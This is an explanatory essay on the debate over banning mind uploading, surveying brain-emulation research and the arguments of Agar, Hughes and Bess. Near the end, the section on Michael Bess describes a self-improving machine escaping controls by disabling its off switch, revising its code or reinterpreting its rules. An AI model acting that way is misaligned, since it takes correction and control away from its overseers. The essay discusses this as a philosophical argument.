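# Should mind uploading be banned? The debate over creating electronic minds that exceed human intelligence

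## What mind uploading is and what a ban could forbid

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, and the resulting mind is called an upload. The usual technical proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of one particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made an upload of a human or any other animal. The field takes its working definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. It is still small, with fewer than 500 people worldwide working directly on brain emulation, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

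Calls for a ban are more about what might follow the copying of a brain than about the copying itself. A mind on a computer might run faster than a brain, exist in many copies and take on improvements that no living brain could, until it became a superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most writing about superintelligence concerns designed AI, which engineers program or train without copying anybody's brain. Uploading would be another way to create it. Some philosophers hold that nobody should create superintelligence by uploading. Others think a ban would prevent something valuable, and still others would forbid creating superintelligence through designed AI but allow creating it through uploading.

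### From a brain to a running model

In the procedure that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers first record neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or molecules that glow when a cell is active. In some experiments they also switch particular neurons on or off to see what the others do. They use the recordings to help set the model's parameters and later to check whether the finished model behaves like the original.

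The next step is to make a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Chemicals fix the dead brain's structure in place, a machine cuts it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs every section. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. People then correct the software's mistakes, which has been the slow part.

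A connectome leaves out much of the information needed to model a brain. The images show where two neurons meet but very little about which chemical passes between them or which receptors pick it up, and those details help determine how strong the connection is. One way to get these details is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until single connections are visible under a light microscope and keeps molecular labels in place.

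The modellers then write equations for the parts. One of the simplest schemes, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, represents each cell as a running total. Incoming signals push the total up or down, and between signals it drains back towards a resting level. When the total crosses a threshold, the cell fires, passes a signal to its neighbours and resets. More elaborate schemes divide a neuron into several compartments, or track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. For the model to learn, its connections must also strengthen and weaken with use.

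Finally, the model needs a body to move and surroundings to sense. The body can be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world. If it behaves differently from the original animal, the modellers know that something is missing from the model and collect more data.

There is no scientific consensus on how fine the detail has to be, says Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for brain mapping, in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet Davy Deng, who works in the same laboratory as Brown, says that scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the worm models more favourably. Some of these models now reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, which is less demanding than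 emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Even a convincing chatbot imitation of a dead relative is therefore not an upload.

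### Destructive, non-destructive and gradual uploading

Slicing a brain destroys it, so the philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, calls this route destructive uploading. He notes a widespread view that it may be the first to become feasible. All the whole-brain mapping that laboratories have done so far at this level of detail supports that view.

Non-destructive uploading would leave the original person alive beside the copy. It would require a scanner that can follow individual neurons and their connections from outside the head. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and there is still none. Functional MRI and EEG, the non-invasive methods that hospitals use, cannot pick out single neurons.

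In gradual uploading, tiny devices would enter the brain and attach to neurons. Each device would learn to imitate its neuron, take the neuron's place and move on to another. The process could take hours or years, and by the end a computer would be doing everything the neurons had done. This is the most speculative route, since nothing like these devices exists.

Destructive uploading leaves one claimant to the person's name, house and marriage, while non-destructive uploading leaves two. Gradual uploading has no obvious moment at which the patient ends and the upload begins. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious at all, and about whether the original person would survive any of these procedures. Chalmers leans towards thinking the person would survive, but writes that he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

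### Why an upload might exceed its original

An exact copy of a person would at first be as intelligent as that person. The argument that it would become more intelligent is that it could be run faster, copied and edited.

Speed gets the most attention, usually through two comparisons. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip's clock ticks a billion times a second or more, at least five million times as often. Signals travel along fast nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second.

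An upload would not necessarily think millions of times faster than a person, because each tick of a computer's clock is one small step of arithmetic and imitating a neuron takes many steps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron for one second takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations, depending on how detailed the model is. A one-gigahertz processor doing one operation per tick could then simulate between 250 and 3,300 neurons in real time, and a mouse has about 70 million. The brain's parts are slow but all run at once, so a computer needs enough hardware to match their combined work before it can run faster than the brain.

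The hardware must also store the emulation and pass data between processors. By the same estimates, a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest processor in their comparison can hold. If a human neuron needs no more memory than a mouse neuron, which is a generous assumption, the 86 billion in a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, spread over about 4,500 to 9,000 such processors that constantly exchange messages. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains, ahead of arithmetic. Much of the delay in a large machine comes from fetching data and passing messages, so the speed of light is a poor guide to how fast the machine runs. The first human upload might well run slower than the person it came from.

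Nothing in these figures limits later uploads to near human speed. Better chips or more money could let an upload run ten or a hundred times as fast as the person it was copied from, though nobody knows how much faster uploads could get. A fast upload would gain less from its speed when it had to wait for a chemical reaction or a reply from a human colleague.

The argument from copying is the strongest, because copying needs no new science once the first upload exists. An uploaded surgeon or engineer who took decades to train could be duplicated with storage and a machine to run the copy on. A thousand copies, each with the same knowledge and habits of work, could divide a problem among themselves. No single copy would be more intelligent than the original, but the group might do in a week what would take one person a working lifetime or two.

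It is harder to judge whether editing an upload would make it more intelligent. A researcher could alter an upload's connections or add new cells, run the altered version beside the original, and keep whichever did better. Nobody could run such a trial on a living person. But scientists don't yet know which details of a brain matter, which makes it hard both to emulate a brain and to work out which changes would make it more intelligent. Uploads could perhaps do that research themselves, and quickly, and many of the more dramatic forecasts depend on their doing so.

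### The state of brain emulation in 2026

The largest connectome so far, by number of neurons, is that of a male fruit fly, which an international consortium published in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report that it contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, covering the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Their group's largest connectome in 2020 covered half the brain of a female fly, with 25,000 neurons. AI did much of the tracing for the male fly, but the reconstruction still took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

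A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The largest piece of one that anyone has imaged at the necessary resolution is a cubic millimetre of cortex. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues published their report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They also estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

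The cost of mapping a brain may fall. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Nearly all the expense is human checking, which AI is taking over. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods cut the cost of checking to roughly that of imaging, at least for cubic-millimetre samples. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers estimate that a complete map of a mouse brain will take 10 to 15 years.

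Recording brain activity lags well behind mapping brain structure. No laboratory has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The best results cover about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm, mostly at rates too slow to detect individual firings. Dead tissue can be imaged slowly, but activity has to be recorded in a living brain as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning how structure gives rise to function in small animals, then inferring the function of larger brains from their maps. Uploading a human would depend on that inference, since nobody expects full recordings of a human brain in the foreseeable future.

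In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video demonstration that reached a far wider public than any of these maps. It shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust settles on them, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the company's account, and posts about an uploaded fly drew millions of views.

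Eon Systems' own technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with some 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes simulated taste or touch to the matching sensory neurons, computes the network's response, and reads a handful of output neurons that stand for turning, walking forward, grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. Activity in the visual system hardly affects the fly's behavior, and learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

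The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the fly-like behaviour came from the virtual body. A body model with walking built in could make even the output of a random number generator look like a fly. A real test would compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's and check whether the model carried one individual's memories. The objection is sound, and Eon Systems had itself warned against taking the results as proof that wiring alone is enough. The older brain model used in the video provides better evidence. Its builders worked from the connectome and simple neurons, without a virtual body, and still recovered much of the circuitry for feeding and grooming. A wiring map therefore carries a good part of a brain's function for some simple behaviours in one insect.

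The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds it increasingly plausible to faithfully emulate brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, potentially within the decade and for at most a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that simulating a human brain is a few decades away. AI could shorten both timelines considerably by tracing neurons and doing more of the research.

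### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the closest thing to a poll on the subject. It surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. Most questions concerned only digital minds whose capacity to be benefited or harmed was at least roughly that of a typical human. Respondents gave probabilities and explained them in writing.

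The respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine learning systems. But they thought machine learning was more likely to produce the first digital mind, giving it a median of 50 percent and brain simulation 15 percent. They put the chance that no digital mind would ever exist at 20 percent. In written answers, respondents attributed machine learning's lead to the money and talent going into it and to the failure of past brain simulation projects to meet their goals.

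Many respondents also expected digital minds to multiply quickly, because copies would be cheap to make and the hardware needed for one would probably be enough for many. That forecast assumed that the first digital mind would be built with machine learning. At least one respondent thought brain simulations might spread more slowly.

These numbers warrant a lot of caution. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that already study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find such minds plausible or important. The 15 percent median is also an estimate of whether human uploads will come first, so a legislator cannot use it to judge how likely they are to be created eventually.

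### What a ban could forbid

People who say that society should prohibit uploading may mean different things. A moral prohibition is the claim that creating an uploaded mind is wrong, whatever the law permits. It may influence scientists who accept it, but it carries no legal penalty. A legal ban is a rule backed by penalties, either in a statute or in national laws that carry out a treaty. A person can accept one kind of prohibition and reject the other. Someone might think uploading is wrong but oppose a law against it because they expect the law to fail or to give the police too much power. Someone else might see nothing wrong with a single, slow, harmless upload but still support a ban because they think a state cannot wait to find out which uploads are harmless.

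A moratorium is a prohibition meant to last until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Caviola and Saad asked about a halt on creating digital minds of any kind until 2040, and opinion was mixed, leaning slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that digital minds would then arrive later, when more was at stake. A moratorium with conditions might last until, say, an emulated mouse had passed agreed tests against recordings from the living animal, so when it ended would depend heavily on who judged the tests.

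Any of these prohibitions also needs an object. There are four main candidates, in the order in which the technology would reach them:

1. Scanning and mapping research. A ban here would stop the connectomes of flies, fish and mice, most of which scientists make for reasons that have nothing to do with uploading, medicine among them.
2. Animal emulation. Mapping could go on, but nobody could run a faithful model of an animal's brain. Projects that aim at one, such as that of Eon Systems, would have to stop short of it.
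3. Running a human emulation at all. Even one upload, at or below human speed, would be illegal.
4. Speeding up, copying or enhancing a human emulation. A person could live on as a single upload at an ordinary human pace, and the law would forbid only the steps that might take the upload beyond its original.

A ban on target 4 fits the worry about superintelligence most closely and restricts people who want to be uploaded the least. It also leaves the smallest safety margin, because once a human emulation is running, its owner can copy it onto another machine without any further discovery, and faster hardware may be enough to speed it up. A ban on target 3 would stop development a full step earlier, and bans on targets 1 and 2 would stop it earlier still, but those two would forbid work that is harmless in itself and that laboratories are already doing.

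Gradual uploading makes it hard to define what target 3 would forbid. A patient becomes a human emulation somewhere between having one artificial neuron and having only artificial neurons, so a law against running human emulations would have to specify how much of a brain a surgeon may replace.

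## The case for a ban: the widening gap in power

Much of the case for banning superintelligent uploads comes from Nicholas Agar, a philosopher then at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. He argues that uploading would be a bad bet for the person who did it, and that people who kept their brains could not count on living safely beside uploads whose power kept growing. The second argument matters more to the question of a ban because it concerns people who never chose to take the risk.

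### Searle's Wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, responds to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to gradually replace their neurons with electronics until they are completely uploaded. Kurzweil argues that technologies improve exponentially, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Because a mind running on a computer is a technology, he expects it to improve exponentially too, until it is millions or billions of times more intelligent than any human.

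A person would gain these benefits only if the upload were conscious. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitable computer could really think and be conscious, while weak AI holds that it could only simulate thinking, as a computer model of a volcano simulates an eruption. Kurzweil accepts strong AI. The philosopher John Searle rejected it, using the example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rule book. The man gives the right answers without understanding them, and Searle held that computers likewise only manipulate symbols, without understanding. If Searle was right, destructive uploading kills the person and leaves a machine that behaves like them.

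Agar does not try to settle the dispute. He treats uploading as a bet on it, which he calls Searle's Wager after Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that people who doubt God's existence should try to believe anyway because the possible reward is infinite. Agar assumes that the procedure destroys the brain, which gives four outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | **A.** You live, with modest enhancements, but miss the greater ones | **B.** You live, with modest enhancements, and escape death |
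| Upload and destroy the brain | **C.** You live, free of disease and far more intelligent | **D.** You are dead, and a machine without conscious thought replaces you |

Agar puts no values on these outcomes, but invented ones can illustrate the bet. Suppose that staying biological is worth 100 to somebody, whether or not computers can think, and that being dead is worth 0. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance that computers can think, a figure Agar uses as an example. The expected value of uploading is then 0.8 times the value of a successful upload, so uploading is the better bet only if success is worth more than 125. For a dying person whose remaining life is worth 5, success need only be worth more than 6.25.

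Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for somebody with terminal cancer, but he thinks few people will be in that position by the time uploading exists. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that medicine will reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than those years pass, and that people alive then could live for a thousand years. Agar's argument assumes only that medicine will reach this point before uploading is possible, which he finds likely because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. Somebody who expected centuries of healthy biological life would have far more to lose by uploading than anybody has today.

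A LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* quotes a review in which the philosopher Michael Hauskeller calls this view curiously techno-optimistic. He has a point, because if emulation matures before the treatments do, even a healthy 75-year-old will be closer to the cancer patient's position than to that of someone with a thousand years left to live, so the bar for uploading will be lower.

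For people with long lives ahead, the bet depends on how much better a successful upload's life would be. Agar thinks it would not be much better, despite the huge gain in intelligence. He points out that most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected return on both is $100,000, because the first million buys a large share of what they want. Moderate enhancements would likewise let people live much longer, avoid disease and learn languages with ease, and few people have desires that only a millionfold increase in intelligence could satisfy. Such an increase might even be a loss by their present standards, since a parent who became vastly more intelligent might no longer care to protect their children, even if they still could.

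The philosopher John Danaher, who worked through the wager in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), wondered whether Agar's two claims are always enough: that death is much worse than living on, and that successful uploading is not much better than refusing. They are not. If p is the probability that Kurzweil is right, and the letters stand for the values of the outcomes in the table, refusing is the better bet when

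(C − A) / (B − D) < (1 − p) / p

The left side is the gain from a successful upload divided by the loss from a failed one. At p = 0.8, the right side is 1/4, so a gain of less than 25 does not justify risking a loss of 100. At p = 0.99, the right side is 1/99, so a gain of just over 1 is enough. Judging whether the gain is too small therefore requires some estimate of how likely Kurzweil is to be right.

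### How much risk is too much

In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, where he first set out the wager, Agar seemed to deny that he needed such an estimate. He wrote that people should not treat the probability that Searle is correct as zero, and that "This is all that the Wager requires." In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy objects that a rule against any action that might cause death cannot guide anybody, because too many actions fall under it. Danaher gives some of Levy's examples in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Crossing the road carries some chance of death, and so do the brain implants that Agar is willing to accept, since they might end a person's consciousness if current ideas about how the brain divides up its work are wrong. Pascal could ignore the size of the probability because his reward was infinite, but none of the outcomes in Agar's table has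 infinite value.

Agar conceded in his published reply to Levy, which Danaher describes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), that the risk must be large enough to matter. His 2011 article had already said that finite stakes require some attempt at probabilities. Agar argues that the risk is large enough. When other people have the same evidence, show no sign of ulterior motives and still disagree, he says, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He calls this epistemic modesty. Searle and others reject strong AI after hearing all the arguments for it, and no experiment is likely to settle the matter.

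To show what it means to take an opponent seriously, Agar imagines an all-knowing being who offers a bet on your philosophical commitments. You win a little money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form. The example is also weak because the prize is so small. If a life is worth 100 and the money adds 0.1, accepting makes sense only for someone who is at least about 99.9 percent sure of being right. Someone very confident in strong AI could therefore still refuse, and that refusal is little guide to whether they should take a bet whose prize might be centuries of life.

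Levy also accuses Agar of changing standpoint partway through his argument, as Danaher explains in another post for IEET. Agar judges the risk as future people who already expect to live for centuries would, but judges the reward as people would today, when a long and healthy life seems enough. A guaranteed £1 million looks better than a 1 percent chance of £150 million to somebody with little money, but it may not to a multimillionaire. People who had already enhanced their bodies and brains might likewise think uploading was worth the risk.

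Agar partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people must decide before they become superintelligent and so cannot weigh the rewards as a superintelligence would. But the people Levy describes are not superintelligent either. They have used up the moderate enhancements Agar recommends and want to know what comes next, and Agar gives little reason to expect them to be as easily satisfied as people are now.

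In his later reply, Agar makes uploading itself look less attractive. The vast intellect that Kurzweil describes might have to merge with others, lose its individuality and end up with values that no human could understand. Philosophical Disquisitions responds that an upload need not go that far. Danaher then asks what a more modest upload would offer that a long, enhanced biological life would not. That is a good question for someone who could have such a life. But Danaher also notes that a person deciding whether to upload cares about which treatments exist at the time, not whether life extension was once likely to come first.

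After this exchange, Agar's wager is narrower than it was at first. It still gives healthy people with long lives ahead a good reason to refuse destructive uploading if they seriously doubt that computers can be conscious, but it gives dying people no such reason. Levy also thinks that the probability of death is lower than Agar recognises, and anybody who agrees will need less reason to upload.

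None of this is much of an argument for a ban. The wager is about prudence, and anyone who dies by losing the bet chose to make it. Agar himself expects some people to upload however irrational it is. The wager also doesn't count against non-destructive uploading. Somebody who is copied unharmed keeps the 100 whether or not the copy is conscious, so outcome D cannot occur. Agar accepts that copying might seem to offer "the best of both worlds". He objects to it because of what would happen once the copies began to improve.

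### A compact with beings that keep getting stronger

Agar starts from a concern raised by the political theorist Francis Fukuyama. Liberal democracies treat their citizens as moral equals, and Fukuyama thinks this works because people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but no group has a decisive advantage. He fears that enhancement could give one group such an advantage and allow it to dominate the others.

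Agar adds that the gap between humans and uploads would keep growing. People who kept their brains would improve slowly or not at all, while uploads, if Kurzweil is right about exponential improvement, would gain power at an ever-increasing rate. Agar accepts that a society might cope with moderate, fairly constant differences, such as those between unenhanced people and the first generations of enhanced ones, but he sees little chance of a stable social compact if the gap keeps widening.

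Suppose, for illustration, that uploads begin level with humans and double their abilities every two years. After ten years they are 32 times as capable, and after twenty years more than a thousand times. Any agreement the two sides reached in year ten would reflect what each could then offer or threaten. By year twenty the uploads would have good reason to reopen it, and the humans would have almost nothing to bargain with. If the gap were constant, even if it were large, the weaker side would at least know how large a disadvantage it faced.

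*Humanity's End* explains more fully why the compact would fail. Falao's master's thesis on the book, *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (2016), and Danaher's blog posts on its eighth chapter both work through the argument. Agar considers two moral theories that posthumans, his word for people enhanced far beyond human limits, might hold. He thinks humans would do badly under both, though neither requires posthumans to be cruel.

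One theory is that morality is a contract between self-interested parties, who accept limits because they gain more from others' restraint than they lose by giving up their own freedom to do harm. What each party receives depends on what it can contribute. Danaher's second post, *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), describes Agar's comparison with dogs. People cooperate with guide dogs and police dogs, and feed and shelter them in return, but nobody concludes that dogs should have the same rights as people. Falao explains that Agar expects human rights to shrink as the gap grows, because human contributions would matter less.

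Contract theorists have an answer to this. John Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing which talents or advantages they would have, and argued that they would choose equal liberties for everyone. Posthumans who reasoned this way would protect humans in case they turned out to be human themselves. *Citizen Cyborg* gives Agar's response that posthumans might not include their enhancements among the advantages they imagine not knowing about, just as people who sympathise with Rawls today do not usually imagine that they might turn out to be dogs.

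The other theory is consequentialism, which judges actions by their overall results. It seems kinder to the weak, and Peter Singer has used it to argue for much better treatment of animals. But Singer also accepts that some experiments on animals may be justified when enough depends on them. Posthumans with richer lives and more ambitious plans might decide that experiments on humans are justified for the same reason. According to Falao, Agar argues that although humans could object in words, their objections might sound to posthumans much as a rhesus monkey's screeches sound to a researcher.

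Agar's worry applies whether or not uploads are conscious. He uses the prefix "quasi" for machines that act as a superintelligence would but may have no conscious thought. A quasi-superintelligent upload could outbid humans for land, outmanoeuvre them in court or design better weapons as well as a conscious one. People who accept Searle's view of computers therefore have as much reason to fear the gap in power as people who reject it.

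The argument depends on how fast the uploads improve. Agar takes exponential growth from Kurzweil and argues only about what would follow if Kurzweil were right. Because hardware limits how fast an emulation can run, the gap could open slowly or stop widening for long periods. A society's power also depends on more than its members' brains. Humans with better computers, factories and weapons would become stronger without changing their own minds. But copying strengthens Agar's argument. Even if each upload stayed at a human level, a group that could double its numbers overnight could soon outnumber everyone else.

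If the danger is the growing gap in power, a single upload living at an ordinary human pace does not create it. Agar's argument therefore supports a ban on speeding up, copying or enhancing uploads much more directly than a ban on uploading itself.

### Equal citizenship as an answer

The sociologist James Hughes, who calls his proposal democratic transhumanism, thinks that humans and posthumans could share a society however much their powers differ. He argues that law and morality now protect people because they belong to the human species. He would instead base protection on personhood, which he attributes to self-aware beings with desires and plans for the future. Falao notes that personhood in this sense has no degrees, so a being a thousand times more intelligent than a human would be no more of a person and have no greater rights.

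Hughes would back this with duties and laws. Citizens would have a duty to help one another reach their potential, anyone who wanted enhancement would have access to it, and makers of mind-enhancing software would have to build in support for empathy. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), his first Philosophical Disquisitions post on the chapter, Danaher reports that Hughes draws a comparison with disability. People already respect the rights and autonomy of citizens whose abilities are well below their own, and Hughes expects posthumans to do the same for humans.

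In Gizmodo's *Beyond the human race and human racism*, Hughes also disputes Fukuyama's history, calling it a fiction that people granted each other rights because they recognised a shared biology. He argues that the ability to communicate and form moral relationships is what matters, and that hardly anybody has imagined a posthuman who could not do that with humans. He calls the attempt to restrict citizenship to one species "human-racism".

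History partly supports Hughes. Societies have extended rights to people who had little power to demand them, which is hard to explain with a theory based entirely on bargaining strength. Uploads would also begin with human memories and moral training, which designed machines might lack.

Agar's main reply is that a moral ideal protects nobody unless people act on it. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of slavery, which continued long after its intellectual defences had failed. Great apes are persons by Hughes's own standard, yet Falao reports Agar's observation that humans destroy their habitats, keep them in zoos and experiment on them. Humans would be depending on posthumans to behave better than humans have.

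Posthumans might be morally better than humans, but Agar doubts anybody knows how to make them so. More computing power makes a mind faster, but he sees no comparable way to make it more just. He also thinks moral truths depend partly on how competent human judges tend to react, so changing a mind's psychology enough could change what is right for it. This second claim is much more controversial. People who think cruelty would be wrong whatever anybody felt about it will reject Agar's claim, and will have less reason to expect greater intelligence to weaken a posthuman's respect for human rights.

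Hughes's comparison with disability has a weakness under any theory of morality. Societies that protect disabled citizens contain millions of voters who are disabled, expect to be, or love somebody who is. Powerful people support these protections because they might need them themselves. An upload could not expect to become biological again, and it might have fewer human friends each year. Hughes's laws could last a long time, but the biological humans they protected would have less and less power to keep them in force.

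In a 2007 exchange that Falao describes, Hughes suggested that if enhancement threatens to worsen inequality, governments should give more people access to it, as they did with literacy. Agar answered that some people, especially members of some religious groups, would refuse it for their children even if it were free. Wider access leaves fewer people behind, but those left behind still face the same gap in power.

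### The burden of proof

Neither Agar nor Hughes can show how posthumans would behave, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Humanity's End*, as quoted in Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar "places the onus on radical enhancement's defenders" to show that they can avoid the dark scenarios he describes. They must show that good outcomes are very probable, not just possible, while opponents need only show some reason to fear the worst.

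The rule is most plausible when one group gains from a risky project and another would suffer if it failed. A factory owner who wants to store explosives beside a school should have to show that this is safe, rather than parents having to prove that the explosives will go off. Agar's argument about power fits this pattern, since uploads would get most of the benefits and biological humans most of the danger, but the wager does not, because the same person would get the benefits and face the danger.

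Taken strictly, though, the rule could stop almost any large change. Nobody could have shown in advance that printing or electricity would very probably turn out well. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have argued that many critics of enhancement favour present conditions simply because they are present. Under their "reversal test", a critic who thinks it bad to raise human intelligence should say whether lowering it would also be bad and, if so, why the present level happens to be best. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Agar answers that attachment to the familiar may not be unreasonable. His own argument about power gives him a better answer, because someone who objects to being outmatched can think human intelligence is well below ideal and still want everyone's to rise together.

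### What Agar concludes

Agar's conclusions vary in strength across his works. The "Just Say No!" that ends the full title of his 2011 article is advice to people who might upload, and the article does not call for legislation. It concludes that people are likely to judge uploading irrational if it means destroying their brains, and it offers the argument about power as "a single warning" against making copies. For the present, Agar suggests encouraging AI researchers to avoid the more dangerous paths, and he ends with "We should proceed with caution." He was still writing about prudence when he returned to the wager in 2014.

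*Humanity's End* goes further. Falao reports that its eighth chapter considers two ways to spare humans a miserable life among posthumans. A society could make radical enhancement compulsory, so that no unenhanced people remained, or it could ban it. Agar prefers the ban, which would prevent people from being born posthuman or making themselves posthuman. *Citizen Cyborg* describes the result more mildly, as regulation of people's plans for enhancement rather than an outright ban. The two accounts are compatible, because Agar would allow enhancement in general and prohibit only the radical kind. He argues that the freedom to enhance oneself does not include a freedom to endanger others.

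In *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), a summary of the book, Agar counts an enhancement as radical when the resulting capacities would "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". Kurzweil's uploads clearly meet that definition. An upload that ran at human speed with human abilities might not, so a ban on radical enhancement might not forbid every human emulation. In a passage quoted by Falao, Agar also accepts that humans might eventually become something no longer human, provided that they changed together and over many generations, in which case nobody would have to live beside people far more capable than themselves.

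Hughes's charge of human-racism applies to this proposal, and Agar admits that the ban may bear a "taint of racism". He replies by distinguishing hostility towards people who exist from a wish that a certain kind of being should never exist, which he calls mere existential prejudice. Racism makes actual people suffer, whereas a ban on creating posthumans would harm no posthuman, since none exist. Agar compares the ban to laws against human cloning, which forbid cloning but would not make a clone any less of a person if one were born. Falao adds that Agar would not necessarily deny citizenship to posthumans who came into existence despite the ban. The reply works well for beings who do not yet exist, but less well for living people who want to upload, because the ban would stop them.

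### From caution to prohibition

Caution could mean funding safety research, licensing laboratories or limiting the speed of uploads. To reach a legal ban on human uploading from Agar's argument, a legislator would have to accept several further claims:

1. Uploads would keep growing in power much faster than everybody else.
2. Their advantage would create a serious risk of grave harm to people who stayed biological.
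3. People could not wait for the harm to appear and then undo it.
4. No milder rule, such as a limit on speed or copies, would make the risk acceptable.
5. Enough people and states would obey a ban for it to reduce the risk.
6. The harm that a ban prevented would outweigh its costs, including the deaths of people who might have survived as uploads.

The 2011 article supports the claims about growing power and danger to humans but does not address the others. Agar's burden-of-proof rule makes the danger easier to establish, because a reasonable fear is enough to meet it. But the rule cannot establish that a ban would work or that a speed limit would fail.

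The historian Michael Bess argues that milder controls would fail. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagines a robot with human-level intelligence and human-like motives. Like a person who exercises or goes back to college, it looks for ways to improve itself. It finds several dozen, redesigns its hardware and software, and becomes more intelligent. It then repeats the process, with the third round taking only about half as long as the first, and within weeks its makers no longer recognise it.

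In Bess's scenario, if the third round takes half as long as the first and the rounds keep shortening in the same proportion, each takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. However many rounds there are, the total time is never more than about 3.4 times the length of the first. A robot whose first redesign took a week would run through unlimited improvements in under a month. In reality something would stop it, such as the time needed to make new chips or the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. If each round were harder than the last by a large enough margin, the rounds would get longer instead of shorter.

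Bess then considers ways of keeping control: an off switch, a built-in moral code, or rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm humans. He thinks they all face the same dilemma. If the machine is not really autonomous, the controls may hold, but the machine will be much less useful. If it is autonomous and highly intelligent, it will eventually find a way round them, perhaps by disabling the switch, revising its code or reinterpreting the rules.

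The dilemma is overstated. People are autonomous, yet locks, laws and lack of money still restrict much of what they do. Similarly, whoever owned the computers running an upload could limit its speed without changing its values or getting its consent. That limit would be most secure while the upload was no more intelligent than the people enforcing it. Bess's argument is therefore more persuasive about a superintelligence that has already escaped such limits than about an upload that has always been under them.

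Bess wrote about robots, and his argument only partly applies to uploads. An upload would inherit a person's ambition along with the rest of the mind, so no engineer would need to give it human motives. But Bess's robot can study its own design, while an upload would be a copy of a brain that nobody designed and might need years of neuroscience research to learn which changes would help. Its early gains would more likely come from faster hardware and extra copies, which outsiders could more easily restrict.

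Bess concludes that humanity should "defer indefinitely" the creation of such beings until it is completely certain that they would do no harm. But he also holds that nobody can know what these beings would be like until they exist. If he is right, nobody could meet his condition, and the deferral would be permanent.

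## Doubts about consciousness as grounds for a ban

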